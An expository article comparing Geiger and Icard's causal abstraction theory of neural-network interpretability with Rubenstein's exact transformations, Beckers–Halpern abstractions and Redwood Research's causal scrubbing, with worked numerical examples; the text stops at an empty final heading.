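# Thomas Icard's causal abstraction compared with Rubenstein, Beckers–Halpern and causal scrubbing

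## What is causal abstraction, and what do Geiger and Icard use it for?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description of a system correctly simplifies a more detailed one. For example, an engineer can predict much of a gas's behavior from its temperature and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. Researchers have applied the theory to weather patterns, brains, batteries and epidemics. Atticus Geiger, an interpretability researcher, and Thomas Icard, a philosopher at Stanford University, apply it to artificial neural networks. They want it to be the foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm people can follow.

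### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates causal abstraction with an algorithm that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The variable S holds x + y, W holds a copy of z, and the output is S + W. On the input (1, 3, 5), S is 4, W is 5 and the output is 9.

A hard intervention fixes a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. Fixing S to 9 in the run above changes the output to 14, because S no longer depends on x and y, and W is still 5. An algorithm that added y and z first would give the same sums on every input, but it would have no variable S to fix. A causal model therefore contains more information than a table of inputs and outputs.

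A neural network meets this definition. Each neuron is a variable, and its rule is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it, followed by a fixed function. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every activation exactly, overwrite it and run the rest. Most complicated systems, such as the weather, do not allow this much access. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call networks "completely closed and controlled systems" for this reason. Networks therefore avoid the usual obstacle in causal inference, which is unmeasured causes. But a network has far too many causal facts, and almost none of them mean anything to a person.

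Abstraction relates two causal models: a low-level model, here the network, and a high-level model, the algorithm proposed as its explanation. It needs two translations. The map τ (tau) turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and the map ω (omega) turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. From any low-level intervention there are then two routes to a high-level state. One can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. Or one can translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if both routes arrive at the same state for every intervention that ω covers:

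τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

Geiger and Icard took this condition, called exact transformation, from earlier theorists. They mostly use a stricter form, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable summarises its own separate group of neurons. Lorenz and Tull (2026) reformulate the theory using category theory in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, and call the agreement of the two routes "the fundamental rule of abstraction". They add that the field has not agreed on which of several closely related versions suits which situation.

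### When is an explanation of a network true?

In *Causal Abstraction* (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues ask when a transparent algorithm is a faithful interpretation of the "known, but opaque" details of a network. The full list of weights and activations is in one sense a complete causal explanation of any output, but it doesn't help anyone understand the principles at work. It is often easy to write down an intelligible algorithm for a task, but much harder to show that the network runs it, since two programs can give the same output for every input and work completely differently inside. They call an account with no tie to the internals a "just-so" story. To avoid this, they require that the algorithm be a causal abstraction of the network. A claim about how the network works then amounts to a long list of predictions about experiments, any of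 which can fail.

This requirement is stricter than that of probing, a common alternative in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some quantity from a network's activations. A probe can succeed by relying on information that the network never uses. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds a quantity that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

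In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what it takes for any physical system, whether a brain or a neural network, to implement a computation. An early answer in philosophy required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states that made their transitions match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that with a free choice of mapping, almost anything implements almost anything. Later philosophers replied that the mapping must respect causal structure, and Icard and his co-authors use causal abstraction to say precisely what that means. Their principle of "no computation without abstraction" holds that a system implements a computation only if the computation, read as a causal model, is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after a reversible re-description of the system in new variables. They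 allow re-description because trained networks tend to spread a single quantity over many neurons, so the natural variables may be directions in activation space instead of individual neurons.

The account also sets three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. An intervention can demonstrate the third condition by setting the part to the wrong value and producing the corresponding wrong answer.

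The programme took about five years to reach this form. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced its basic experiment in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They credited Icard with the insight that algorithms can be read as causal models, and acknowledged that the method was "not yet formally grounded". The 2021 paper, which Icard co-authored, grounded it in constructive abstraction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) turned the test into a way of training networks in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. A first version of the general theory, *Causal Abstraction*, appeared in January 2023. In March, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search, which learns where in a network a variable is represented. In May, *Interpretability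 at Scale* applied the approach to the language model Alpaca. The journal version of the theory was published in May 2025 and the philosophical paper that August.

### A worked example: hierarchical equality

Both 2025 papers use a task that psychologists give to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation, both "same" or both "different". An obvious algorithm has inputs a, b, c and d and three further variables:

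- Y1 = [a = b]
- Y2 = [c = d]
- Z = [Y1 = Y2]

The square brackets stand for "true if the statement inside holds, false otherwise".

To test whether a network runs this algorithm, Geiger and Icard use the interchange intervention. It runs a model on a base input while fixing some internal values to those they take on a different, source input. Take (A, A, B, C) as the base and (A, B, C, C) as the source, and carry Y1 over from the source:

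| Run of the algorithm | Y1 | Y2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | true | false | false |
| Source (A, B, C, C) | false | true | false |
| Base, with Y1 from the source | false | false | true |

The answer is false for each input on its own but true after the swap, so a network cannot pass this test by repeating its answer to either input.

Making the same swap in a network requires an alignment, which specifies which neurons correspond to each high-level variable and how their values translate. In the journal paper, Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that an alignment would exist. Two input neurons encode each object. In the first hidden layer, the first four neurons correspond to Y1 and the other four to Y2. The output neuron with the larger value, of the two, gives the answer. A later hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

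Geiger and colleagues use a smaller version in the philosophical paper, which a reader can run with pencil and paper. Its first hidden layer has four neurons, which compute a − b, b − a, c − d and d − c and replace any negative result with zero. The first two neurons are equal only when a = b, so together they stand for Y1, and the other two stand for Y2. The rest of the network computes

| |a − b| − |c − d| | − 0.99 |a − b| − 0.99 |c − d|

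and again replaces a negative result with zero. The result is positive when exactly one of the pairs matches, so a positive output means "false" and zero means "true".

We can write A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2. For the base input (0, 0, 1, 2), the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is 0.01, which means false. For the source input (0, 1, 2, 2), the layer is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the output is again 0.01. Copying the first two neurons from the source run into the base run makes the layer (0, 1, 0, 1). The formula then gives 0 − 1.98, which the network replaces with zero, so the answer is true, as the algorithm requires.

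Agreement between the network and the algorithm on one combination of base and source inputs is only one piece of evidence. In the journal paper's version, each of four positions holds one of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for Y1, another 6,561 for Y2, and 531,441 when the experimenter fixes both variables from two separate sources. The companion code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

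The aligned neurons' values for a given input translate to the value of Y1 or Y2 for that same input, so the experimenter does not have to guess the translation. If two inputs produced identical hidden values but different values of Y1, the alignment would already have failed. Hidden values that no input produces have no translation, so the tests use only swaps. Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, contrasts interchange interventions, which only use values that the network produces for some input, with steering a network or adding noise to it.

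In a network that learned the task from examples, Geiger and his co-authors found no groups of neurons that lined up with Y1 and Y2, but they did find a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. Rotation is a modest re-description, and the least settled part of Icard's account is how much more re-description to allow. The philosophical paper gives an awkward example, a circuit that computes the final answer in a single step from all four inputs and also stores whether the first pair matches, which nothing else in the circuit uses. No variable represents whether the second pair matches, but the stored value and the final answer together determine it, so a reversible relabelling turns this circuit into the Y1, Y2, Z algorithm. Under the relabelling, setting Y1 to true means overwriting one variable and rewiring another so that it depends only on c and d.

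Most people would hesitate to say that this circuit runs the algorithm, but the principle does not rule it out. The paper also discusses a general theorem of this kind. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given a suitable re-description. Icard and his co-authors accept much of this. Even a contrived re-description gives ways to control the system, which matters a lot on an interventionist view of explanation. They argue that what it lacks is generalisation. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by running the algorithm, she should also solve it with shapes and arrows, once she can tell up from down. A contrived mapping supports no such prediction. They suggest that it may be sensible to allow only linear re-descriptions, such as rotations, for networks, but they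 don't claim that this is right everywhere. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which re-descriptions one is willing to allow.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

A large trained network rarely matches the high-level model on every interchange intervention, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of these interventions after which the two give the same output.

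The paper on training networks gives an example of a network that behaves perfectly but has an IIA below 100%. The network computes "x1 and x2", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One hidden neuron, standing for x1, holds 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2. The other, standing for x2, holds 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2. The network answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1, which happens only when both inputs are 1. If the base is (0, 1) and the first neuron takes its value from the source (1, 0), the algorithm has two true values and answers "true", but the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25%. A single training step on one of the failed swaps raised the IIA to 100% and left the ordinary behaviour unchanged.

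Full abstraction requires every aligned variable to have the right value after an intervention, whereas IIA compares only outputs. Suppose an algorithm copies an input bit x into P, copies P into Q, and outputs Q. Suppose the network has corresponding bits p and q, but both copy x directly, and the output is 1 when an odd number of the bits x, p and q are 1. If x is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, replacing p with its source value gives the bits 0, 1, 0, and replacing q gives 0, 0, 1. The output is 1 in both cases, matching the algorithm. Every other swap of a single variable matches too, so IIA on such swaps is 100%. Yet changing P in the algorithm changes Q, while changing p in the network doesn't change q, so the algorithm misdescribes how the network works internally. Swapping p and q together, from different sources, would reveal the error in this case, but comparing outputs can't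 check a variable that doesn't affect the output.

Geiger and colleagues show in the training paper that an IIA of 100% does establish abstraction if the hypothesis keeps a single intermediate variable and the experimenter tries every pair of inputs. Realistic inputs form too many pairs to try, so researchers sample. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate, so researchers also have to choose what to sample. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, nonetheless equates IIA with the degree to which the algorithm faithfully abstracts the network. This is a reasonable working convention, but it overstates what matching outputs can show when a hypothesis has several intermediate variables.

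An average score also doesn't show where an explanation fails. The explanation may hold for most kinds of input and be useless for one kind, and the score can't distinguish this from errors scattered at random. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for regions of the input space where the model matches the explanation on every swap. The 2020 paper had already taken this approach, before the score existed. Geiger and colleagues used 2,678 examples of simple inferences between sentences, 1,202 of them with negation, and ran a swap for every pair at one location in the language model BERT, about seven million in total. They then searched for sets of examples on which the model always matched their algorithm, and the largest they found had 98 members.

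## How does the framework build on Rubenstein and on Beckers and Halpern?

The requirement that both routes lead to the same state is older than its use on neural networks. It comes from work on a general problem in science, which is that models of one system at different levels of detail can predict different effects for the same intervention. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) defined exact transformation, a definition that Geiger and Icard later adapted. Sander Beckers, a philosopher, and Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, argued that Rubenstein's definition accepts too many models, and proposed stricter definitions.

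### Exact transformations

Each of Rubenstein's models has variables, rules and a probability distribution over outside influences, so an intervention leads to a distribution over states instead of a single state. Each model also has a list of allowed interventions. For example, in a room with two light bulbs and a window, the list might include removing either bulb or both, but not covering the window.

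The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if some map ω translates each allowed low-level intervention into an allowed high-level one that produces the same distribution over the high-level variables. Every allowed high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one allowed low-level intervention. The map must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation.

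Rubenstein and colleagues show that the two routes can agree without this second condition. Suppose x1 is normally 1, x2 varies, and the high-level model tracks only their sum. Fixing x2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and fixing x1 to 0 as well makes it 0. If we translate these interventions as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", the routes agree for both. But the second low-level intervention includes the first, whereas their high-level translations contradict each other.

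Their motivating case is a real confusion in medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and trials of diets that changed it gave conflicting results. The total adds together LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. With made-up numbers, let the risk be LDL − HDL:

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| 125 | 75 | 200 | 50 |
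| 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

Each of these diets sets total cholesterol to 200, but together they produce three different values for the risk. The transformation fails because the high-level model must have a single risk value at 200. It would succeed if HDL stayed at 50 in everyone, because the risk would then always be the total minus 100. So whether total cholesterol counts as a causal variable depends on which diets are possible.

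One of their theorems explains the failure. In a linear system, one can replace a group of causes by its average, and a group of effects by its average, if every cause has the same total influence on the effects. LDL and HDL don't meet this condition because their influences are opposite. Rubenstein et al. prove similar results for leaving out variables on which nobody intervenes, and for describing a process by the equilibrium it settles into. They warn that allowing more interventions would make these transformations inexact.

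### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, made two objections. One is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a mismatch between models. Two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other if the only intervention allowed is doing nothing and one setting of the outside influences is certain in each. Each model then has only one state that can occur, and τ can send everything to that one state of the other model.

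Beckers and Halpern's remedy is the uniform transformation. A transformation is uniform if, for every distribution on the low-level model, some distribution on the high-level model makes the transformation exact. They prove that this is equivalent to being able to translate the low-level outside influences into high-level ones so that the two routes agree for each setting of those influences, which means the probabilities no longer matter.

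Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, reply that this objection does not apply to their framework, which takes the effects of interventions as basic instead of deriving them from equations. They attribute the problem to structural equation models, where the same outside influences determine both the ordinary behaviour and the behaviour under intervention. The objection therefore still applies to the models Rubenstein used.

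The other objection is that ω has too few constraints. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, X1 determines X2 in one model, and the two variables are unconnected in the other. Suppose the only allowed interventions are setting X1 in the connected model and setting both variables to the same value in the unconnected one. Corresponding interventions always give the same results, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X1 causes X2 in only one of them.

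The same freedom can rescue the cholesterol model. If the only allowed interventions are diets that set both LDL and HDL, we can translate the 150 + 50 diet as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 100", the 100 + 100 diet as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 0", and so on. The two routes now agree for every diet, even though total cholesterol has no effect on risk in the high-level model, because the translation supplies the risk that the model was supposed to predict.

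Beckers and Halpern therefore compute ω from τ. They apply τ to every low-level state that is compatible with an intervention. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that high-level one. Otherwise, ω is undefined for that intervention. Fixing LDL at 150 and HDL at 50 does not directly restrict the risk variable, so it can only translate to "set the total to 200", and the cholesterol model fails, as it should.

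A τ-abstraction uses this ω and also requires τ to map at least one low-level state to each high-level state. Without that requirement, the high-level model could contain a switch that is on in every translated state, with arbitrary rules for what happens when it is off. It would then be more detailed than the system it is meant to simplify.

A strong τ-abstraction has to work for every high-level intervention, and for every low-level intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern give an example that fails this requirement. The low-level model has an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass translates to doing nothing, because every combination of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies. The energy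 model is still a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions set velocity, height and mass together. Beckers and Halpern consider it sensible and useful in that form, so they keep the weaker definition.

Constructive abstraction also requires each high-level variable to have its own separate group of low-level variables. In Beckers and Halpern's voting example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and the high-level model records each group's total. An intervention that sets all 33 votes in a group can be translated into the high-level model, but one that changes a single vote cannot. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice, and conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions.

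### Approximate abstraction

Each of these relations either holds or fails, and few scientific models would satisfy them. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure the distance between the results of the two routes. Their basic measure is the largest distance over all allowed interventions and outside influences, using the most favourable translation of the outside influences. The distance is zero exactly when the high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level one.

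Suppose the cholesterol model predicts a risk of 50 whenever the total is 200. For the diets in the table it is wrong by 50, 0 and 50. The worst-case error is 50, and the average is 33.3 if the diets are equally common.

The worst case can mislead when it almost never happens. One could in principle set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version that weights each way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability, and takes the worst case only across the high-level interventions. If 80% of people with a total of 200 reach it by the 125 + 75 diet, and 10% by each of the other diets, the expected error at 200 falls to 10.

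They also show that it matters which model is approximated. If a high-level model is within some error of an exact abstraction, it is an approximate abstraction with at most that error. But if the low-level model is simplified first, a small error can grow at the high level, because τ may map two nearly identical low-level states to very different high-level ones. This can happen in a network, where a slight change in an activation can change a high-level value from "true" to "false".

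### What Geiger and Icard changed

| | Rubenstein and colleagues | Beckers and Halpern (τ-abstraction) | *Causal Abstraction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Part of every model | Not needed | Left out |
| ω | Some suitable map must exist | Computed from τ | Given along with τ |
| τ | Defined for every low-level state | Defined for every low-level state | May be undefined for some |
| Interventions | A chosen set of hard interventions | Hard interventions that τ can translate | Any that form an "intervention algebra" |

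In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Icard and their co-authors leave out probabilities because the networks they study are deterministic. They call the difference between specifying ω and only requiring that it exist "inessential". That seems right, but a specified ω can be as contrived as any other, so their general definition of exact transformation does not answer Beckers and Halpern's second objection. Their definition of constructive abstraction does answer it, because the alignment determines both τ and ω.

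Allowing partial maps has larger consequences. Beckers and Halpern require a translation for every combination of values that a group of variables could take, while Geiger and Icard require one only for some combinations, in practice those that an input produces. This makes the definition usable on neural networks, whose neurons could take endlessly many meaningless values, but it also means that their version of constructive abstraction is a weaker condition than Beckers and Halpern's.

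They also generalise approximate abstraction. The user chooses a measure of similarity between high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the scores into one number. Taking the largest distance as the statistic gives a worst-case measure like that of Beckers and colleagues. IIA, the share of exact matches, is another special case, and by that measure the cholesterol model gets one diet in three right. Depending on the user's choices, the same model has an error of 50, an error of 33.3 or an accuracy of 33%, and the theory does not specify which to use.

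The framework's main addition is the interventional, a generalisation of the hard intervention. An interventional takes a variable's old rule and returns a new one, so the result can depend on the value the variable would otherwise have had. For example, an interventional that sets the tens digit of a number to 9 turns 347 into 397 and 12 into 92.

Operations this general could be almost anything, so the framework defines intervention algebras, which are collections of operations that behave like hard interventions. For example, setting a number's tens digit and setting its units digit give the same result in either order, and setting the tens digit twice leaves only the second value. The digits therefore act as separate variables, even though the model stores a single number. Flipping a bit does not belong to an intervention algebra, because flipping it again restores the original value.

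This lets a variable be spread over several neurons. In one of their examples, a small network computes "x1 and x2" from two bits, but its two hidden neurons hold the bits in coordinates rotated by 20°:

| Input (x1, x2) | Neuron Y1 | Neuron Y2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 |

The output neuron undoes the rotation, adds the two results and outputs "true" if the sum is 2. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source, we want to change x1 to its source value, 1. Copying only Y1 from the source gives the hidden values (0.94, 0.94). Their sum after undoing the rotation is 1.77, so the network outputs "false". If we instead rotate the hidden layer back, replace the first coordinate and rotate again, we get (1.28, 0.60), and the network outputs "true". No fixed value of Y1 would do this for every base input, because the right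 value also depends on x2.

Rotating a network's activations loses no information, and Icard and his coauthors prove that any such reversible re-description is an exact transformation. This justifies re-describing a network before looking for a constructive abstraction of it.

They also prove that every alignment breaks down into three simple operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. In the four-neuron equality network described earlier, one merges the two neurons that compare a with b into a single variable, then merges that variable's values so that (0, 0) becomes "true" and everything else becomes "false". In the larger network, one first drops the later hidden layer. Each operation discards something specific, which makes it easier to say what an explanation leaves out.

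### Unifying the definitions

Many of the definitions are now closely related, and researchers have recently tried to derive them from a single one. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps that preserve them. They treat a causal model as a map that assigns mechanisms to a graph, and an abstraction as a systematic translation between two such maps. Their definition covers constructive abstraction, but they leave open whether it also covers Rubenstein's exact transformations.

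They also offer counterexamples to Beckers and Halpern's conjecture, in which concepts correspond to directions in a network's activation space that are tilted relative to the neurons' axes. In one, two concepts lie at right angles to each other. In another, three concepts share a two-dimensional space. They say these are strong abstractions that are not constructive, but do not work through a proof.

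The examples probably do not refute the conjecture as Beckers and Halpern stated it. Their definition translates only hard interventions. In the example with two concepts, fixing one neuron restricts the network to a line that is tilted relative to both concepts, so it does not translate to setting either concept alone. A strong abstraction must allow each concept to be set alone, so this example does not qualify. With three concepts in two dimensions, a linear τ cannot reach every combination of the concepts' values. The examples do show that the conjecture is of little help for networks, where researchers want to intervene on tilted directions.

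Lorenz and Tull cover more of the field, including exact transformations and abstractions based on rotated variables. They distinguish upward translations, which map particular low-level interventions to high-level ones, from downward translations, which map a high-level question to the low-level question that implements it. Researchers usually present causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is often more fundamental.

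Lorenz and Tull also find that Englberger and Dhami's definition needs a correction, and that the corrected version is stricter than constructive abstraction. It requires the two models to agree about interventions, and also requires each rule of the high-level model to match an identifiable piece of the low-level model. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often real examples meet this standard.

### Inputs outside the test

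Every definition in this family is relative to a set of interventions, so it is unclear when an abstraction can be used to predict results outside that set. An explanation can be exactly right for every tested input and still be wrong about the next one.

The four-neuron equality network, for example, implements the algorithm perfectly when objects are coded as 0, 1 and 2, but it can fail if we add an object coded as 200. In the input (0, 1, 0, 200), neither pair matches, so the algorithm answers "true". The network computes 199 − 0.99 − 198 = 0.01, and a positive output means "false". The original tests were correct, but more tests on the original objects would not have revealed the problem.

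No tested input produces the second pair's hidden values, (0, 200), so the alignment does not translate them and the theory does not strictly make a false prediction here. The input (5, 6, 9, 9) is also new, but its hidden values, (0, 1, 0, 0), are familiar from the tests, and the network answers correctly. Checking whether a new input produces familiar hidden values is therefore a sensible precaution, but it is not a guarantee, because a new input whose objects differ might still produce a value that stood for "match" in the tests. Ruling that out requires some reason to think that the network computes the variable in the same way for the new inputs, which agreement on the old ones does not provide.

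## How does causal scrubbing differ from the Geiger–Icard test?

Geiger and Icard test an explanation by making the same change to the network and to the high-level model and comparing their outputs. *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2022, also replaces activations with their values on other inputs. But it makes only replacements that shouldn't hurt the network's performance if the explanation is right, makes as many of them as possible at once, and checks whether the network still performs well.

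### The algorithm

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that explains it, and a correspondence that pairs each node of the explanation with one node of the network. Under the hypothesis, unpaired parts of the network don't matter. The correspondence does not specify how values in one graph translate into values in the other. Researchers may redraw the network's graph, for example by splitting one component's output into several parts, as long as the new graph gives the same result for every input in the dataset.

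The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random and start at the output node.
2. For each node that feeds into the current one and has a partner, draw a random input that gives the partner the same value as the reference input does.
3. Compute that node's activation by repeating the procedure from there, with the newly drawn input as the reference.
4. For the nodes that feed into the current one and have no partner, draw a single input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
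5. Compute the current node from all these activations.

In the four-neuron equality network, the reference input (0, 0, 1, 2) makes Y1 true and Y2 false. The neurons for Y1 can take their values from (2, 2, 0, 0), where Y1 is also true, and those for Y2 from (0, 1, 2, 0), where Y2 is also false. The hidden layer is then (0, 0, 2, 0) and the output is 0.02, which still means "false".

Redwood Research calls these replacements resampling ablations. Many researchers instead set a supposedly unimportant component to zero or to its average value. Redwood objects that this tests the effect of deleting the component, when the hypothesis is only that it carries no relevant information about the particular input. A random replacement removes that information but keeps the component's usual range of values.

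The score compares the network's average loss, a measure of error, before and after scrubbing. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the work, define the share of loss recovered as

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

where the shuffled loss is what the network gets when its outputs are paired with the wrong inputs' labels at random. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%. The share can also be negative or exceed 100%, and the draft warns that it is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

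### Results on two small models

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which classified strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers had already studied it by other means and had three claims about its attention heads, the components that move information between positions:

- **Claim 1:** Three heads supply the important information. Two of them check that the string starts with "(" and has as many opening as closing parentheses. The other checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
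- **Claim 2:** The two counting heads rely on the first symbol and on an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses.
- **Claim 3:** The depth head relies on whether the depth is negative at each position.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. The test of the last hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

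The 72% figure overstates how well the scrubbed network performed. Its loss was 1.22, while a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced", the true share in the data, would have had a loss of 0.57. Because the network is extremely confident, shuffling the labels produces an enormous loss, much of which is easy to recover. Redwood's researchers still considered the result meaningful because they expected that recalibrating the scrubbed network's confidence would be enough to make it much better than the constant guess.

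The other experiment concerned induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. In the usual explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed A last time. Redwood Research tested this explanation in a two-layer model, and it recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then let the later head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information from the first layer reach it, and accounted separately for three heads that attend to repeated tokens. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. Scrubbing was therefore useful for improving an explanation as well as for rejecting one.

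### Where the two tests disagree

An interchange intervention often changes the answer, and the high-level model has to predict the change. Causal scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model. It uses the explanation only to choose replacements, then compares the network's behavior with and without them. A practical advantage is that the explanation's output can be of a different type from the network's. For example, the explanation can end in a yes-or-no answer while the network's graph ends in a continuous loss.

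It also leaves a gap. Suppose we explain the equality network with the right Y1 and Y2 but the wrong final rule, "Y1 and Y2" instead of "Y1 = Y2":

| Y1 | Y2 | Network | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | false |
| false | false | true | false |

If Z is the output node, Redwood's pseudocode draws one input that matches the reference on Y1 and another that matches it on Y2. It never uses the value of Z, so it allows the same replacements as it would for the correct explanation. The network's answer never changes, and the wrong explanation passes perfectly. In an interchange intervention, the network's output differs from the explanation's whenever Y1 and Y2 both end up false. If the four combinations are equally likely, IIA is 75%.

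The gap closes if the graph continues after Z to a node that computes the loss, as in Redwood's parenthesis experiment. The algorithm must then replace Z's activation with one from an input that has the same value of "Y1 and Y2". It can therefore swap the last three rows of the table, although the network answers "true" on one of them and "false" on the other two. The scrubbed network's accuracy falls to 2/3. Shuffled labels would give 1/2, so the explanation recovers only a third of the accuracy above chance. Researchers who use scrubbing should therefore include the loss node, or at least check the explanation's answers on ordinary inputs.

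A vaguer hypothesis can pass even with a loss node. If each node of the explanation stores everything it receives, no two different inputs count as equivalent. Scrubbing then makes no replacements, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score without explaining anything. A good score means little unless the hypothesis is specific enough to permit many replacements.

Scrubbing also catches some false explanations that a simple interchange test misses. For example, a network might have five identical nodes that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and an output that follows the majority. In a false explanation, two nodes check "at least 5", two check "at most 10", one checks both, and the output is "true" if at least four of the five are true. If we replace the value of one node at a time, the network and the explanation always agree, because both still give the base input's answer.

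We can now scrub the network with the inputs 1, 7 and 18. When the reference is 7, the nodes that supposedly check "at least 5" can take their activations from 18, and those that supposedly check "at most 10" can take theirs from 1. The real nodes are false on both 18 and 1, so four of the five nodes are each true only half the time, and the majority is true in 11 of 16 equally likely cases. Scrubbing therefore lowers the network's accuracy on 7 from 100% to 69%.

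In early papers, Geiger and his colleagues replaced only one high-level variable at a time, so their test would have accepted this explanation. Later versions replace several at once. If the base input is 7 and both "at least 5" nodes take their values from the run on input 1, three nodes remain true, which is enough for the network's majority but not for the four that the explanation requires.

Scrubbing also remains stricter because of treeification. If a node B affects the output both directly and through another node C, an ordinary run uses the same value of B on both paths. Scrubbing treats the network as a tree with a separate copy of B on each path, and the copies can take their activations from different inputs.

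For example, suppose each input is a bit with an irrelevant colour, which can be red, green or blue. B passes on the bit and its colour. C reads both B and the input, and passes on the bit and both colours. The network gives the right answer unless three different colours reach the output. Ordinary interchange interventions on B and C can combine at most two colours, so they never reveal the fault. Scrubbing draws the three colours independently, so the fault appears in the 2/9 of runs where all three differ.

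It is debatable whether an explanation should fail for this reason, since no real input mixes colours. The failure may be irrelevant if the goal is to predict what a network does on real inputs, but it may matter if the goal is to edit activations safely. Treeification can also be slow, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, whereas a single interchange intervention takes only about as long as running the two models.

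### How Geiger and Icard classify it

*Causal Abstraction* describes causal scrubbing as an ablation method that tests whether a circuit, a selected part of the network, is sufficient for a behaviour. Scrubbing never intervenes on the researcher's explanation, so Geiger and Icard do not treat that explanation as the high-level model. Their high-level model has only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that is off in an ordinary run and on during scrubbing. The prediction is that turning the switch on does not change the output. In their terms, passing the scrubbing test therefore does not establish that the explanation is an abstraction of the network.

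The paper's restatement of the algorithm draws a separate input for each unimportant node that feeds into the current one, whereas Redwood's pseudocode uses one input for all of them. This can change whether a hypothesis passes. Suppose two unimportant nodes always hold opposite values, 1 and −1 or −1 and 1, and the output is their sum. The values always cancel when they come from the same input, but fail to cancel half the time when they come from separate inputs, so a hypothesis that ignores both nodes can fail.

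The restatement also chooses replacements that match the reference on the current node's own value. At the output of the equality network, this means matching on "Y1 and Y2", so the wrong rule fails even without a loss node, with 2/3 agreement. The paper scores the share of individual runs in which the output stays the same, whereas Redwood compares average performance. The paper incorrectly equates the two measures.

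### False hypotheses that pass

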